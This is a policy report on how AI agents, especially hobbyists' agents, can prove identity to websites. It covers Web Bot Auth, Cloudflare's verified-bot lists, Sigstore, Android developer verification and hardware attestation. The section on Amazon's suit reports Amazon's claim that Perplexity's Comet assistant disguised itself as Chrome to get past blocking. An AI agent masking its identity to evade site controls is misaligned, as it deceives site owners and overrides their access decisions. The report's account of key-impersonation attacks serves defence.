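None of these parties has much reason to care about a hobbyist's agent. If he owns his domain, he can keep his address and move to another host or CA when one turns him away. If he loses the domain or free subdomain, he loses the address that sites recognise. A hobbyist who plans to use an agent for years should probably pay for a domain.

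Singh argues that hosting a directory is impractical for many individuals and small organisations, because they may run agents on home networks or temporary cloud machines and control no stable web address. He may be exaggerating the difficulty for people who can already run an open-weight model, since uploading one file is easier than running a model. But somebody who installs a ready-made agent on a laptop won't want to manage a domain.

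He proposes that a registry operator publish directories for many people, each of whom keeps their own private key. Before publishing a public key, the operator would ask the applicant to sign a random value to prove they hold the matching private key. Software can do this without staff, and a wildcard certificate could cover every applicant's subdomain. This is perhaps the closest the protocol allows to a Let's Encrypt for agents, though it would issue names rather than certificates.

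According to Singh, though, one abusive user could get everyone else in a shared directory blocked, because at least one widely used verification programme treats all the keys in a directory as belonging to a single agent. He recommends a separate subdomain for each user, which works with existing verifiers. But a free service would attract some abuse, and a site that saw enough of it from the subdomains could still block the parent domain, which would block the hobbyist too.

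### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at agent.example signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not identify the agent's operator, show that the agent is harmless or prove that anyone authorised the request. The hotel can't learn from the signature the hobbyist's name or whether a guest asked the agent to make a booking.

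Of the four claims a credential can make, Web Bot Auth covers continuity and, when the agent uses the reserved path, control of a domain name. It doesn't cover accountability or the software the agent runs. An operator can add some of this information in a separate file, and *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a format for it that agent registries could use. But the operator writes the file, so a site would need some other reason to believe it.

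The protocol treats the address as the agent's identity, so the agent can change keys without losing a good record. The hobbyist adds a new key to the directory, has the agent start signing with it, and later removes the old one. A site that recognised agent.example before the change still recognises it. If the site identified the agent only by its key, it could not connect the new key with the old one.

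Sites continue to accept a removed key until their saved copies of the directory expire, and the sample directory in the draft lets them keep a copy for a day. If a thief copies the hobbyist's private key, the hobbyist can remove the matching public key from the directory at once, but he can't alert the sites, because Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a key. He can limit the damage by making copies expire sooner, though sites then have to fetch the directory more often. Singh's software sets the limit at five minutes.

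An address can also change owners. If the hobbyist lets agent.example lapse, whoever buys it next can publish new keys there, and sites may keep giving the new owner the treatment the old one earned. The draft has no protection against this. Protection would require a record of ownership changes, or a site that watches for sudden changes in behaviour.

An agent with a bad record can also drop its address and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this, explaining that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Preventing it would require identity checks on operators. The draft tells sites to ignore anything after a question mark in an address, so that an agent can't turn one key file into a thousand identities. But an operator can still create as many by putting copies of the file at different paths on one host, outside the reserved path. Any effective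 limit has to come from how difficult or expensive it is to get extra identities, which the protocol doesn't control.

Web Bot Auth also puts the privacy of people who run their own agents at greater risk than that of a large company's customers. Millions of customers may share the company's agent address, so it reveals almost nothing about any one of them. The hobbyist's agent shows every site the same address, which only he uses, so sites that compared their records could track him from one to the next. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to a specific person and suggest keys for a role, a company or a piece of automation. The hobbyist can't really follow that advice, because any name he gives his agent still points to one person. He could use a different address for each site, but then his agent would start out unknown at each one.

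### What the working group may and may not standardise

Meunier published the first two drafts in April 2025 and presented them to the IETF's HTTP group in May with a live demonstration (Meunier, 2025). In July, site owners and AI companies explained what they wanted at an exploratory IETF session in Madrid. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), the BBC's representative said that bots made 23% of the requests to its site, even though it used robots.txt to turn bots away, and that it needed a stable way to identify them. Vercel, a hosting company, was verifying over 100 bots by a mixture of methods and had to maintain a library to keep track of them. OpenAI wanted to identify its agents so that sites could let them in.

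In his slides *Web Bot Auth*, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare asked for a system that small sites could deploy easily and that didn't create a new choke point at the root of identity. The protocol does fairly well on the second request, since it has no central issuer of its own and any domain owner can take part. But it inherits the choke points of the Web PKI, because a site has to decide which CAs to trust when it connects to a directory. If a CA issued a false certificate for agent.example, an attacker who diverted the site's connection could use the certificate to supply their own keys.

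At the end of the session, 120 people agreed that the IETF was the right place for the work and one disagreed. The working group began in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group's charter covers search crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, crawlers for AI training, and AI agents that act for users on websites meant for people. It excludes agents that talk to each other or to interfaces built for software. The group also may not authenticate the person behind an agent, define a vocabulary for bots' intentions, or find ways to tell undeclared bots from people.

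It also may not track or assign bots' reputations. This matters most to hobbyists. A site can use Web Bot Auth to recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but the protocol gives the site no way to share its opinion with other sites, so a hobbyist's agent that has behaved well on one hotel's site for a year is still unknown to the next hotel. But a delivery network that handles traffic for millions of sites can privately build up such a record, and the famous agents that visit those sites most will have the longest records. It is probably wise to keep the IETF from judging bots, but the exclusion leaves that job to the companies that see the most traffic.

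It was at first unclear whether the charter would cover hobbyists. In Madrid, David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said that an agent running on a laptop was outside the initial charter. The approved text does not exclude such agents, and it includes AI agents acting on behalf of end users. The September draft doesn't prevent a laptop from signing requests either.

### Objections at the November 2025 meeting

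The support in Madrid didn't last. When the group met in Montreal in November 2025, three experienced engineers, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell, objected that it was discussing solutions before agreeing on the problem. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations and went back to discussing the background. By the end of the meeting, according to the IETF (2025) minutes, Schinazi acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter, which the IETF had approved less than two weeks earlier.

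Campbell, of the identity company Ping Identity, suggested mutual TLS, a form of the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, as a less demanding approach. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the visitor presents one too and proves during connection setup that it holds the private key. That proof applies to one connection, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere, as they can with a signed header. Three days earlier, Campbell (2025) had answered a message in which Christopher Patton of Cloudflare wrote that he and Jonathan Hoyland worried that signed requests might not be secure enough for the purpose. Campbell asked what had happened to a proposal for agents to signal that they could present a certificate, and Patton (2025) pointed him to a summary of the feedback on the mutual TLS proposal.

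The drafts contain an answer to Campbell, though the minutes record none. Many sites sit behind a delivery network, which ends the visitor's TLS connection and opens another to the site. The site's server takes no part in the handshake with the agent, so it has to rely on what the network reports about the certificate. A signature in the headers can pass through to the site, which can check it directly. Meunier and Major also point out that signing needs no change to the TLS software. An earlier comparison, *draft jhoyla bot auth use cases*, adds that browsers often show users confusing prompts when a site asks for a certificate.

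The group's preference for signed headers over mutual TLS also removes much of the case for a new CA for agents. With mutual TLS, a hobbyist would normally want a client certificate from a CA that sites accepted. Let's Encrypt has been phasing out those certificates, so somebody would probably have had to build a free CA for agents. With Web Bot Auth, the hobbyist needs only an ordinary website certificate, though signed headers give weaker protection against replay.

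Hoyland raised a different problem in Montreal, which is that anyone can copy somebody else's public key and publish it at their own address. The copier can't sign anything with it, but a site that already associates the key with a famous company might treat the copier's address as another of the company's. Meunier and Major now state that recognizing a key under one domain gives a site no information about the same key under another.

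In a more dangerous variant, an attacker publishes his own key at his own address and sends a signed request, and the site saves the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but gives the famous company's address. If the site looks up saved keys by identifier alone, it finds the attacker's key, confirms the signature and credits the request to the company. The company can't notice because the site never contacts the company's directory. The September draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and the key together, which stops the attack at any site that follows the rule.

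As a further safeguard, a directory's server can sign its response with the private key for each public key it lists. Someone who only copied the public keys from another directory can't do this. Singh saw no verifier that required these signatures. His hosted directories couldn't provide them because the host doesn't hold its users' private keys, so he suggests that users sign their own statements for the host to publish.

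Other objections concerned the purpose of the work. Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without identifying particular bots, and he and Barnes later proposed an anonymous alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026). Several people feared that sites would use identification to block bots with good reasons to stay unrecognised. Alissa Cooper asked whether identity was only a poor substitute for behaviour, which is what sites care about. She also said that commercial operators would be fine and that the group should concentrate on well-meaning independent operators with few resources. Daniel Gillmor predicted that if sites and undeclared bots continued their contest regardless, the work's main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

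Meunier conceded that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said that he and his colleagues also wanted bots to get fair access to the internet. The minutes record no direct reply to Gillmor. Gillmor's prediction is hard to test until more sites check signatures, but the protocol doesn't rule it out. Although the protocol makes signing easy for everyone, each site can still choose to reward only the signatures it already recognizes.

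The group kept working on both approaches. Its agenda for July 2026 gave 40 minutes each to signed requests and to the anonymous alternative (IETF, 2026). It adopted the signing draft about six weeks later. By then it had missed its April deadline for sending a finished specification to the IETF's steering group.

### How much of a free credential already exists

A hobbyist can already make a free or nearly free credential that shows continuity and control of a name, and Let's Encrypt does most of the issuing. A new certificate authority for agents that checked only domain names would repeat the work Let's Encrypt does for the key directory. It would be useful only if it offered more, such as a check on who is accountable, or if it gave names to people who don't have them, as Singh's hosted directories would.

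Support for the credential is much less universal on the receiving side. Singh's tests found that some major verifiers lag behind the drafts. Besides the one that rejects the newer header format, at least one requires the signature to cover the site's name and won't accept the full address instead. A hobbyist can work around both problems by using the older format and signing the site's name, but he can't make a site fetch his key or treat him any better once it has.

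## Cloudflare's lists of approved agents

A site that has verified a hobbyist's signature still has to decide whether to let his agent in. Many site owners leave much of that decision to Cloudflare, which keeps a directory of bots and agents and sets the defaults for how its customers' sites treat them. In *Your site, your rules* (2026), a post on Cloudflare's blog, Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across the company's network "a deterrent with teeth".

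### Who can get on the list

In January 2025, a one-person project had almost no chance of getting its agent onto Cloudflare's list of verified bots. The company's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, or about one every 86 seconds. The threshold existed because Cloudflare looked for bots in a sample of its traffic and could have missed less active ones.

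In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category for "signed agents". *The age of agents* (Lee, 2025) defines these as agents that are directed by end users and run on a platform that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth and follows Cloudflare's policy. The first four were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), and Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which rent out remote browsers.

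Cloudflare now uses the single label Verified for both crawlers and agents. Its *Verified bots* policy requires an agent to identify itself by a Web Bot Auth signature, by a published list of network addresses with a stable user agent, or by reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name behind an address. The agent must also obey robots.txt and keep its request rate reasonable, and Cloudflare must not have seen it attack sites or get around their owners' wishes. Cloudflare has dropped the traffic minimum, and none of these criteria requires the operator to be a company.

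Any Cloudflare customer can apply through a form in the dashboard, and opening an account is free. According to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* (2026), software now checks each submission for duplicates, tests whether the user agent is distinctive enough, and confirms that the claimed proof of identity works, for example by validating a signature. A bot that passes can enter the directory immediately, and Cloudflare's staff review the doubtful cases. Until August 2026, staff reviewed every submission by hand, although the number of submissions per year had grown about sevenfold since 2023.

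The hobbyist who publishes a key at agent.example should therefore qualify. His agent fits Cloudflare's "Direct" label, which is for bots with a single operator who usually runs them on their own equipment. The automatic checks cover only how his agent identifies itself. Cloudflare has to judge behaviour from traffic, so a new agent with no record probably meets the second requirement by default. But Laxman counts only "hundreds of bots" in the directory, so very few individuals can have been accepted so far.

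Getting approved is harder for people who run a popular open-source agent at home. Only the operator of a Direct bot can send requests under its name, so if 10,000 people run the same program, each needs a separate key and entry. The project can't include a shared private key in the program, because anyone could copy it. It could apply as an Intermediary, Cloudflare's label for a service that many end users direct, but it would then have to run and pay for the servers that sign all their requests.

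Users could also rent a browser from a listed service such as Browserbase and keep running their open-weight model at home. This gets them recognised without any new issuer, but all their traffic to the sites they visit then passes through a company. Cloudflare is testing a way for such services to pass on information about the customer behind each request, which would let a site trust Browserbase but still refuse a hobbyist who uses it.

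Cloudflare alone decides who gets the label. Laxman promised that rejected operators would see the reason and could try again after correcting the submission. For some weeks afterwards, they still had to ask customer support for the reason, according to an earlier version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, but the dashboard now shows it. The policy names nobody outside the company who could overrule a rejection.

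Cloudflare can also remove an agent whose traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or whose software has unpatched vulnerabilities. After repeated violations, it may remove everything the organisation runs. This gives a large company more to lose than a hobbyist, who has one agent and could come back under a new domain.

### What a listing is worth

Cloudflare's default settings used to let every Verified bot through. In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that Cloudflare would keep blocking unverified bots by default, but would let a Verified bot through only if the site allowed its category. The three categories are search crawlers, training crawlers, and agents acting for a person. Site owners can allow each category, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertising. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, blocking a category also blocks the Verified bots in it.

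Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has recommended that new sites block agents on pages with ads. It recommends that new sites without ads let agents in. Lee and Becker explain that an ad is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page. Cloudflare lets owners ask training crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, but PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* reports that it offers only a block for agents.

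Under the change, sites that had turned on Cloudflare's earlier Block AI Bots switch would also start blocking agents on pages with ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. The switch was mainly meant to block training crawlers, so some owners are probably blocking agents without having chosen to.

These defaults are fairly generous to the hobbyist's hotel search. A hotel's own rate page probably carries no ads, so a new hotel site on the recommended settings would admit his agent, if it is Verified, on the same terms as ChatGPT's. A travel comparison site with ads would refuse both. But Cloudflare's enterprise customers can also write a rule for a single bot, and a hotel chain's staff are much more likely to write one for ChatGPT than for agent.example.

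Large companies can also bargain over the defaults. In July Cloudflare announced that sites which blocked training would soon block any crawler that collects pages for both search and training, including those of Google, Apple and Microsoft. It then held talks with the operators, and by the September deadline it had created a new label, Accountable, for operators who met four conditions or promised to meet them by a set date. One condition was to let sites opt out of AI summaries. All three companies got the label, and their crawlers can still reach sites that refuse training if the owner chooses a new setting that allows it.

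This also gave site owners controls they had lacked. But Cloudflare had a strong reason to find a compromise, because fewer than 1% of its customers' sites block search crawlers. Hobbyists don't have that kind of leverage, though Laxman lists, as a longer-term goal, a way for operators to ask websites to let them in.

### A list that anyone can publish

Cloudflare's directory need not be the only one. A June 2026 draft by Guerreiro and colleagues, two from Cloudflare and one from Amazon, defines a common format for agent registries. A registry is a text file with one web address per line. Each address leads to a card, a short file in which an operator describes an agent. The card's fields, almost all optional, include the agent's name, a contact address, its usual user agent, the number of requests to expect, whether a user triggers each visit or the agent crawls on its own, and where to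 find the agent's public keys.

Anyone can publish a registry on a file server or a code-sharing site such as GitHub. A site can import a registry or add individual agents to its own list. The site's server can then fetch the cards and keys in advance and check from time to time for changes. When the hobbyist's agent arrives, the server already has his key, so it doesn't have to fetch a file from a stranger's address during the visit. That removes one of the main obstacles he faces with Web Bot Auth alone.

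The format covers how to write and distribute a list, but each publisher decides whom to include and how carefully to check the cards. A publisher can notify sites when it removes an agent, and Guerreiro and colleagues advise sites to confirm the removal against the full list. The format also allows private registries that only authorised sites can read, so a small operator might never find out that one had removed his agent.

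A registry lists individual agents, whereas a browser's root store lists certificate issuers. Once a browser accepts Let's Encrypt's root, it accepts Let's Encrypt certificates even for new websites that the browser company has never heard of. A new agent stays unknown to sites until a publisher adds it to a registry and the sites download the new version.

Removing a hobbyist from a registry causes trouble for only one person, so the registry's publisher may not spend long on the decision. A browser maker has more reason to be careful about dropping a large CA, because that causes trouble for many innocent websites.

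Still, a registry could do much the same job as a free issuer if a non-profit published it and automatically added every agent whose operator proved control of a domain name. Sites would then have to choose which registries to import. Whoever made that choice for millions of sites would have roughly the power of a root store's owner, and Cloudflare would presumably make it for sites on its network.

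### The case against identifying bots

EFF helped found Let's Encrypt but opposes the effort to identify bots by signature. The two positions are compatible because Web Bot Auth identifies a site's visitors, while Let's Encrypt's certificates identify the site itself. EFF fears that sites would use signatures to block anyone they wish, including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. A site that admitted only preapproved bots could charge them, and researchers, archivists and start-ups might be unable to afford it. EFF also worries about accessibility tools and about journalists who collect public data for investigations. It supports the working group's other aim of protecting sites from bots that overload them.

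A site can already block any bot it detects. Signatures help it make reliable exceptions, which it must do to charge bots for access. Cloudflare launched its Pay-Per-Crawl marketplace in July 2025, so EFF's concern about payment is well founded. The strength of EFF's concern about dissidents depends on whether signing stays voluntary in practice. A dissident can leave her bot's requests unsigned, but she may then lose access to sites on a network that blocks unverified bots by default.

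Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a free archive of the web, made a more practical argument to the working group in December 2025. Its representative, Greg Lindahl, said that lists of network addresses were easily available for many of the larger good bots and could be useful even if they didn't cover every good bot. His message included data on sixteen such lists from nine organisations, among them Google, OpenAI and Common Crawl.

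This weakens the claim that sites urgently need signatures to recognise well-known bots. But it also suggests that signatures could help hobbyists more than large companies, which can already identify themselves by IP address. A hobbyist on a home connection usually has no fixed address to publish.

Other critics accept the protocol but object to Cloudflare's role. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (2025) complains that operators had to apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare delisted agents that became inactive. The post calls this quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

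Cloudflare has since dropped the traffic minimum from its published criteria, which deals with hobbyists' main complaint. It still writes the criteria, decides who meets them and sells the service that blocks everyone else. It also runs a remote browser for agents, which it listed as a signed agent on the day that category opened. This is a conflict of interest even if Cloudflare has never taken advantage of it. Lee and Becker concede that this kind of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and say that small sources of traffic need privacy.

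### Site owners' replies

Site owners have a good answer to some of this. They pay for the servers, and EFF acknowledges that AI bots can slow a site down or take it offline. A small shop that gains nothing from an automated visitor has no obvious duty to serve it. Laxman stresses that each owner on Cloudflare's network has the final say on what traffic to allow. Owners also seem to be selective about what they refuse, since only 17% of Cloudflare's customers restrict AI training and far fewer block search. But many owners never change a default, so the company that sets it decides for them.

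Cloudflare also has competitors. According to *web-bot-auth: The Bot Authentication Protocol Explained*, a post on a personal blog, the hosting company Vercel accepts signatures as proof of identity. Amazon's web firewall began checking them in November 2025 and admits verified AI agents by default on part of its service. If several networks and registries compete, a hobbyist rejected by one can try another. But this won't help him at a particular hotel, because the hotel's owner chooses the network, and the hotel may import only a registry that doesn't list his agent.

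### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A site may know who runs an agent and still not want it, as Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claims that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising Comet's assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

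In November 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it keep Comet out of Amazon's store. According to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), Amazon sued the same month under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon complained that Comet violated its terms of service, made shopping worse and created privacy risks.

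In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Retail Insight Network reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, first suspended the order and then reversed it. On 4 August, the appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win on either law. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that, on the facts before it, it is the user who accesses Amazon's website, using the AI assistant as a tool. The judges also found that an injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and restrict the development of a new technology.

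Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on how the Act applies to such agents. The court sent the case back for further proceedings, so the ruling is not a final judgment. Amazon said it remained confident and was considering its next steps.

The ruling probably helps hobbyists. A person who runs an agent on his own computer is both its user and its operator, so the court's reasoning seems to apply to him at least as well as to Perplexity's customers. But lifting an order against Perplexity doesn't oblige Amazon to serve Comet, and Amazon can still try to detect and block it.

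A credential wouldn't have helped Perplexity much, because Amazon already knew that Perplexity ran Comet, and proof of identity would have resolved none of Amazon's complaints. If Amazon's account is accurate, Comet's assistant gained access by looking like Chrome, much as the unlabelled browser did in the census of merchants' sites.

EFF's warning about competitors seems relevant here, since an assistant that compares shops could send Amazon's customers elsewhere. A hotel might refuse a hobbyist's agent for much the same reason, if it wants guests to book through its own website and see its offers there.

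The decision could also make identification more valuable to site owners and riskier for agents. Owners who can't rely on computer-access law to keep an agent out will depend more on recognising and blocking it. An agent that signs every request is the easiest to recognise, so its operator needs some assurance that sites will treat it better than an agent that hides its identity. Cloudflare partly provides this by recommending that sites without ads admit Verified agents, but each owner can stop admitting them by changing one setting.

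## Sigstore and Android developer verification

Cloudflare checks who an agent is and also sets the default that determines whether many sites admit it. In software distribution, these two jobs are sometimes separate and sometimes combined. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, certifies who signed a file, and the people who download it decide whether to trust the signer. Under Android developer verification, Google checks developers' identities and also decides whether their apps install normally on most Android phones.

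### Signing a program with Sigstore

Programmers could sign their software long before Sigstore, but they had to guard a private key for years and get the public key to every user, so many of them didn't bother. Red Hat, Google and Purdue University launched Sigstore in 2021 to remove that work, and Google compared it to Let's Encrypt.

Suppose the hobbyist wants to publish the program that runs his agent. He starts a Sigstore client, which generates a new key pair and prompts him to log in to an account he already has. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Fulcio* gives GitHub, Google and Microsoft as examples of login providers. The provider returns a signed token containing his email address. The client sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and issues a certificate linking the key to the address. The certificate is free and lasts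 ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.

The client signs the program and discards the private key. According to Sigstore, the client then records the program's hash, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log like the ones that list website certificates. After signing, the hobbyist has no private key to protect from theft, but his email address stays in the log permanently.

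Someone who downloads the program can check that the signature matches the file and that the certificate leads to Fulcio's root. The certificate expired long ago, so she also needs the log's timestamp to show that he signed within the ten minutes. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that the log's operator could forge timestamps more easily over short periods than over long ones, and that somebody has to monitor the log.

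The signature protects her only if she also knows the real author's address and her software checks for it. A stranger can add a virus to the program, sign it under his own address and get an equally valid certificate, because Fulcio doesn't check whether signers are honest or their programs safe.

### Sigstore's root keys and login providers

Sigstore is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), according to Evertrust's *Sigstore*. The foundation is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which gets much of its money from technology companies. To check a signature, software needs Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key. Sigstore distributes both through The Update Framework, a system for delivering files securely. When the project set this up in 2021, it gave root keys to five people from different companies and universities, and any change to the root needed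 signatures from three of them.

An issuer of agent credentials could copy this arrangement cheaply. It would stop one person or employer from replacing the root alone, but it wouldn't settle who makes the issuer's policies, such as which login providers to accept. People who dislike those policies can run their own copy of Fulcio, but they have to persuade others to accept its root.

The login providers are a weaker point. Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as proof of identity, so a hacked or dishonest provider could obtain certificates in any of its users' names. A user could discover this only by watching the log. A provider could also close the hobbyist's account, and he would lose the address by which people recognise his work. Microsoft owns GitHub, so two companies control all three of Chainguard's examples.

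If an agent issuer accepted these logins, hobbyists would not need to own a domain, but they would depend on large technology companies, some of which run agents themselves.

When OpenSSF declared Sigstore ready for general use in October 2022, people had used it to make more than four million signatures. npm and PyPI, the main package collections for JavaScript and Python, have since added support for it. Much of the signing is automatic, because the service that builds a new version of a program can log in to Sigstore without human help. Hosting companies spread Let's Encrypt in a similar way.

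But signature counts don't show how many people check the signatures. Python's usual installer still accepts unsigned packages, so an author who doesn't sign rarely loses users. As a result, Sigstore doesn't shut anyone out, but authors have little reason to sign.

### Registering an Android app

Google (2025) announced in August that it would require developers to register even if they distributed their apps outside its Google Play store. The rule applies to certified devices, meaning those that come with Google's services. According to Mint's *Google to block sideloading of apps from unverified developers on Android devices*, the rule doesn't affect modified versions of Android or some Chinese phones sold without those services.

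Suppose the hobbyist turns his program into an Android app and offers it on his website. He has to pay $25 and show Google a government ID to get a full account. A company also needs a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier that can take up to 28 days to obtain, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*.

He then registers the app's package name, which Android uses to tell apps apart. As Google's *Android developer verification* explains, he proves that the app is his by uploading a copy signed with his private key. He keeps the key to himself, but if he loses it he can't register the app. Sigstore's users don't have this problem, because they use a new key each time they sign.

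Google wants to stop people who distribute malware from returning under a new name after it removes their apps. It compares developer verification to an ID check at an airport, because it confirms who the developer is but doesn't review the app's content. Mint reports that, in Google's internal data, the risk of malware was 50 times higher for apps from the internet than for apps from Google Play. Google also reviews the apps on Play, so this figure doesn't show how much identity checks help. Google says abuse by anonymous developers fell after it introduced similar checks on Play in 2023, which is better evidence, though it comes from the company itself.

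### F-Droid's objections

F-Droid, a non-profit app store for free and open-source software, warned in September 2025 that the rule would create a "choke point" (Ticong, 2025, *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*). Neowin's *Google's shocking developer decree struggles to justify the urgent threat to F-Droid* reports that F-Droid says it can't comply. It can't make its developers register with Google, and it refuses to register their apps itself because that would take away the developers' control over distribution.

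F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* (July 2026) argues that verification can't stop anyone from distributing malware for the first time. It says verification at most slows down someone Google has already caught, who then has to create or buy another account. Google describes the benefit in much the same way, so they mainly disagree about whether slowing repeat offenders justifies making everyone else register.

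F-Droid suggests that Google instead look more closely at new apps that have extensive permissions or come from suspicious sources. It also mentions a 2023 proposal to let users choose among several verifiers. That system would be closer to Sigstore, and no single company could exclude a developer. But Google is particularly worried about scammers who talk victims through installing an app, and a scammer could just as easily talk a victim into choosing a careless verifier.

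Another concern is that the contract lets Google end a developer's access for distributing malware but, according to F-Droid, doesn't define the word. Google Play already bans ad blockers, and F-Droid fears that Google, which earns money from advertising, could eventually call them all malware and block them everywhere. F-Droid doesn't show that Google plans to do this, but a developer who lost an account over such a decision would have no other registrar to turn to.

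F-Droid says more than 70 organisations, including EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union, signed an open letter against the programme, and Cybernews' *Users accuse Google of trying to make Android more like iOS* reports over 318,500 signatures on a petition. Some hobbyists also object to the cost. In Cybernews' *Android developers outraged*, one developer asked why he should pay Google $25 for an app that earned him nothing.

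### Google's changes and the start of enforcement

In November 2025, after complaints from developers, Google (2025) promised a separate account for students and hobbyists, and a way for experienced users to install unregistered apps. Both became available in August 2026.

The limited account is free and requires no government ID. Google at first let holders share apps with 20 devices and later raised the limit to 50, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source, with a side door* (2026). That is enough for a family or a small club, but a hobbyist who wants to offer his app to the public still needs a full account. He can install the app on his own phone from a computer without registering anything.

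Strangers who want his unregistered app must use what Google calls the advanced flow. They turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They then confirm the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google says restarting cuts off a scammer's call and the wait gives the victim time to think.

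These seem like sensible precautions against phone scams, and users need to complete them only once per account. But many people who are only curious about a hobbyist's app will probably give up. Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours* adds that the process runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without changing the operating system. So Google could make the process harder or remove it at any time. The page also says there is "no opt-out", which is no longer accurate.

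Google also began enforcement more narrowly than it had planned. Its original timeline required that, from September 2026, every app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand come from a verified developer. Keverenge's *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (2026) reports that the rules took effect there on 30 September, but only for seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. IlSoftware.it's *Android e sideloading* confirms that the rules don't yet apply to apps that people download directly from a website or from other stores.

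That exemption is temporary. In November 2026 Google said it would extend verification to every country from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and reaching all other sources over several months. UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*, citing Ars Technica, says Google expects the system to be fully operational by 1 March 2027. Until then, it will be hard to tell how many hobbyists register, give up or rely on the advanced flow.

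Google says registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs. F-Droid objects that developers on Google Play didn't choose to register, because Google enrolled them under their existing agreements. Google's *Android developer verification* confirms that Play registers 99% of its apps automatically. The install figure therefore shows that the rule will affect few installs, but it is almost no evidence of what developers outside Play think. Many of the hobbyists whom the rule affects most are probably in the remaining 1%.

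### Identifying developers and admitting them

If Sigstore refused to give the hobbyist a certificate, he could still publish his program, and people who trusted him could install it. Once Google's rule covers apps from every source, an app whose developer account Google has closed will no longer install normally on most Android phones. This difference in power matters more than the difference in what information the two schemes collect. Even if Google dropped the fee and the ID check, it would still decide who could distribute apps without warnings and delays.

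For agents, Web Bot Auth is closer to Sigstore, and Cloudflare's Verified label is closer to Google's scheme, though the label demands less and site owners can override it. But a site owner has little reason to make an exception for an unfamiliar agent, whereas an Android user who waits 24 hours to install an app from an unverified developer already wants that app.

Google's limited account may be a useful model. A delivery network could let agents with unverified operators make a few requests, enough to search for a hotel but not to copy a whole site. For the limit to work, the network would have to prevent one person from opening hundreds of these accounts.

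### Proving which model an agent runs

A site might also want to know what software an agent runs, perhaps because it trusts one model more than another. In 2025 OpenSSF released a tool for signing models. It computes a hash of each file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with Sigstore or a key the developer already has. A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model can then check that the files came from its developer and that nobody has changed them since.

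This protects the hobbyist from a tampered model, but it doesn't help the hotel whose site his agent visits. The hotel receives web requests and never sees the model's files. His agent could send the developer's signature, but the signature is public, so an agent running a different model could send the same one. If an honest hobbyist compresses the model to fit his graphics card, or trains it further on his own examples, the hashes change and the developer's signature no longer matches. He can sign the new version himself, but then the hotel has to trust his description of what is in it.

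Hardware attestation could connect the files to the running agent. Some processors contain a private key, and the chip maker certifies the matching public key. When the machine starts a protected environment, the processor computes a hash of the program loaded into it. That program checks the model's files before using them. The hotel sends a random value so the operator can't reuse an old report, and the processor signs a new report containing that value and the program's hash. The hotel checks the signature against the chip maker's root certificate and compares the program's hash with that of a program it trusts.

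The report must also include the public key the agent uses to sign its web requests. Otherwise, the operator could get a report from one machine and send requests from another running different software. If the model runs on a graphics processor, the hotel also needs evidence about that chip.

All of this relies on a few companies, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, to protect their root keys and certify only genuine chips. The hobbyist also needs hardware with these features, which chip makers offer mainly on servers and data-centre graphics processors. The gaming card in a home computer usually lacks them. He could rent a suitable server, but he would then pay a cloud company to run a model he could run at home for little more than the cost of electricity.

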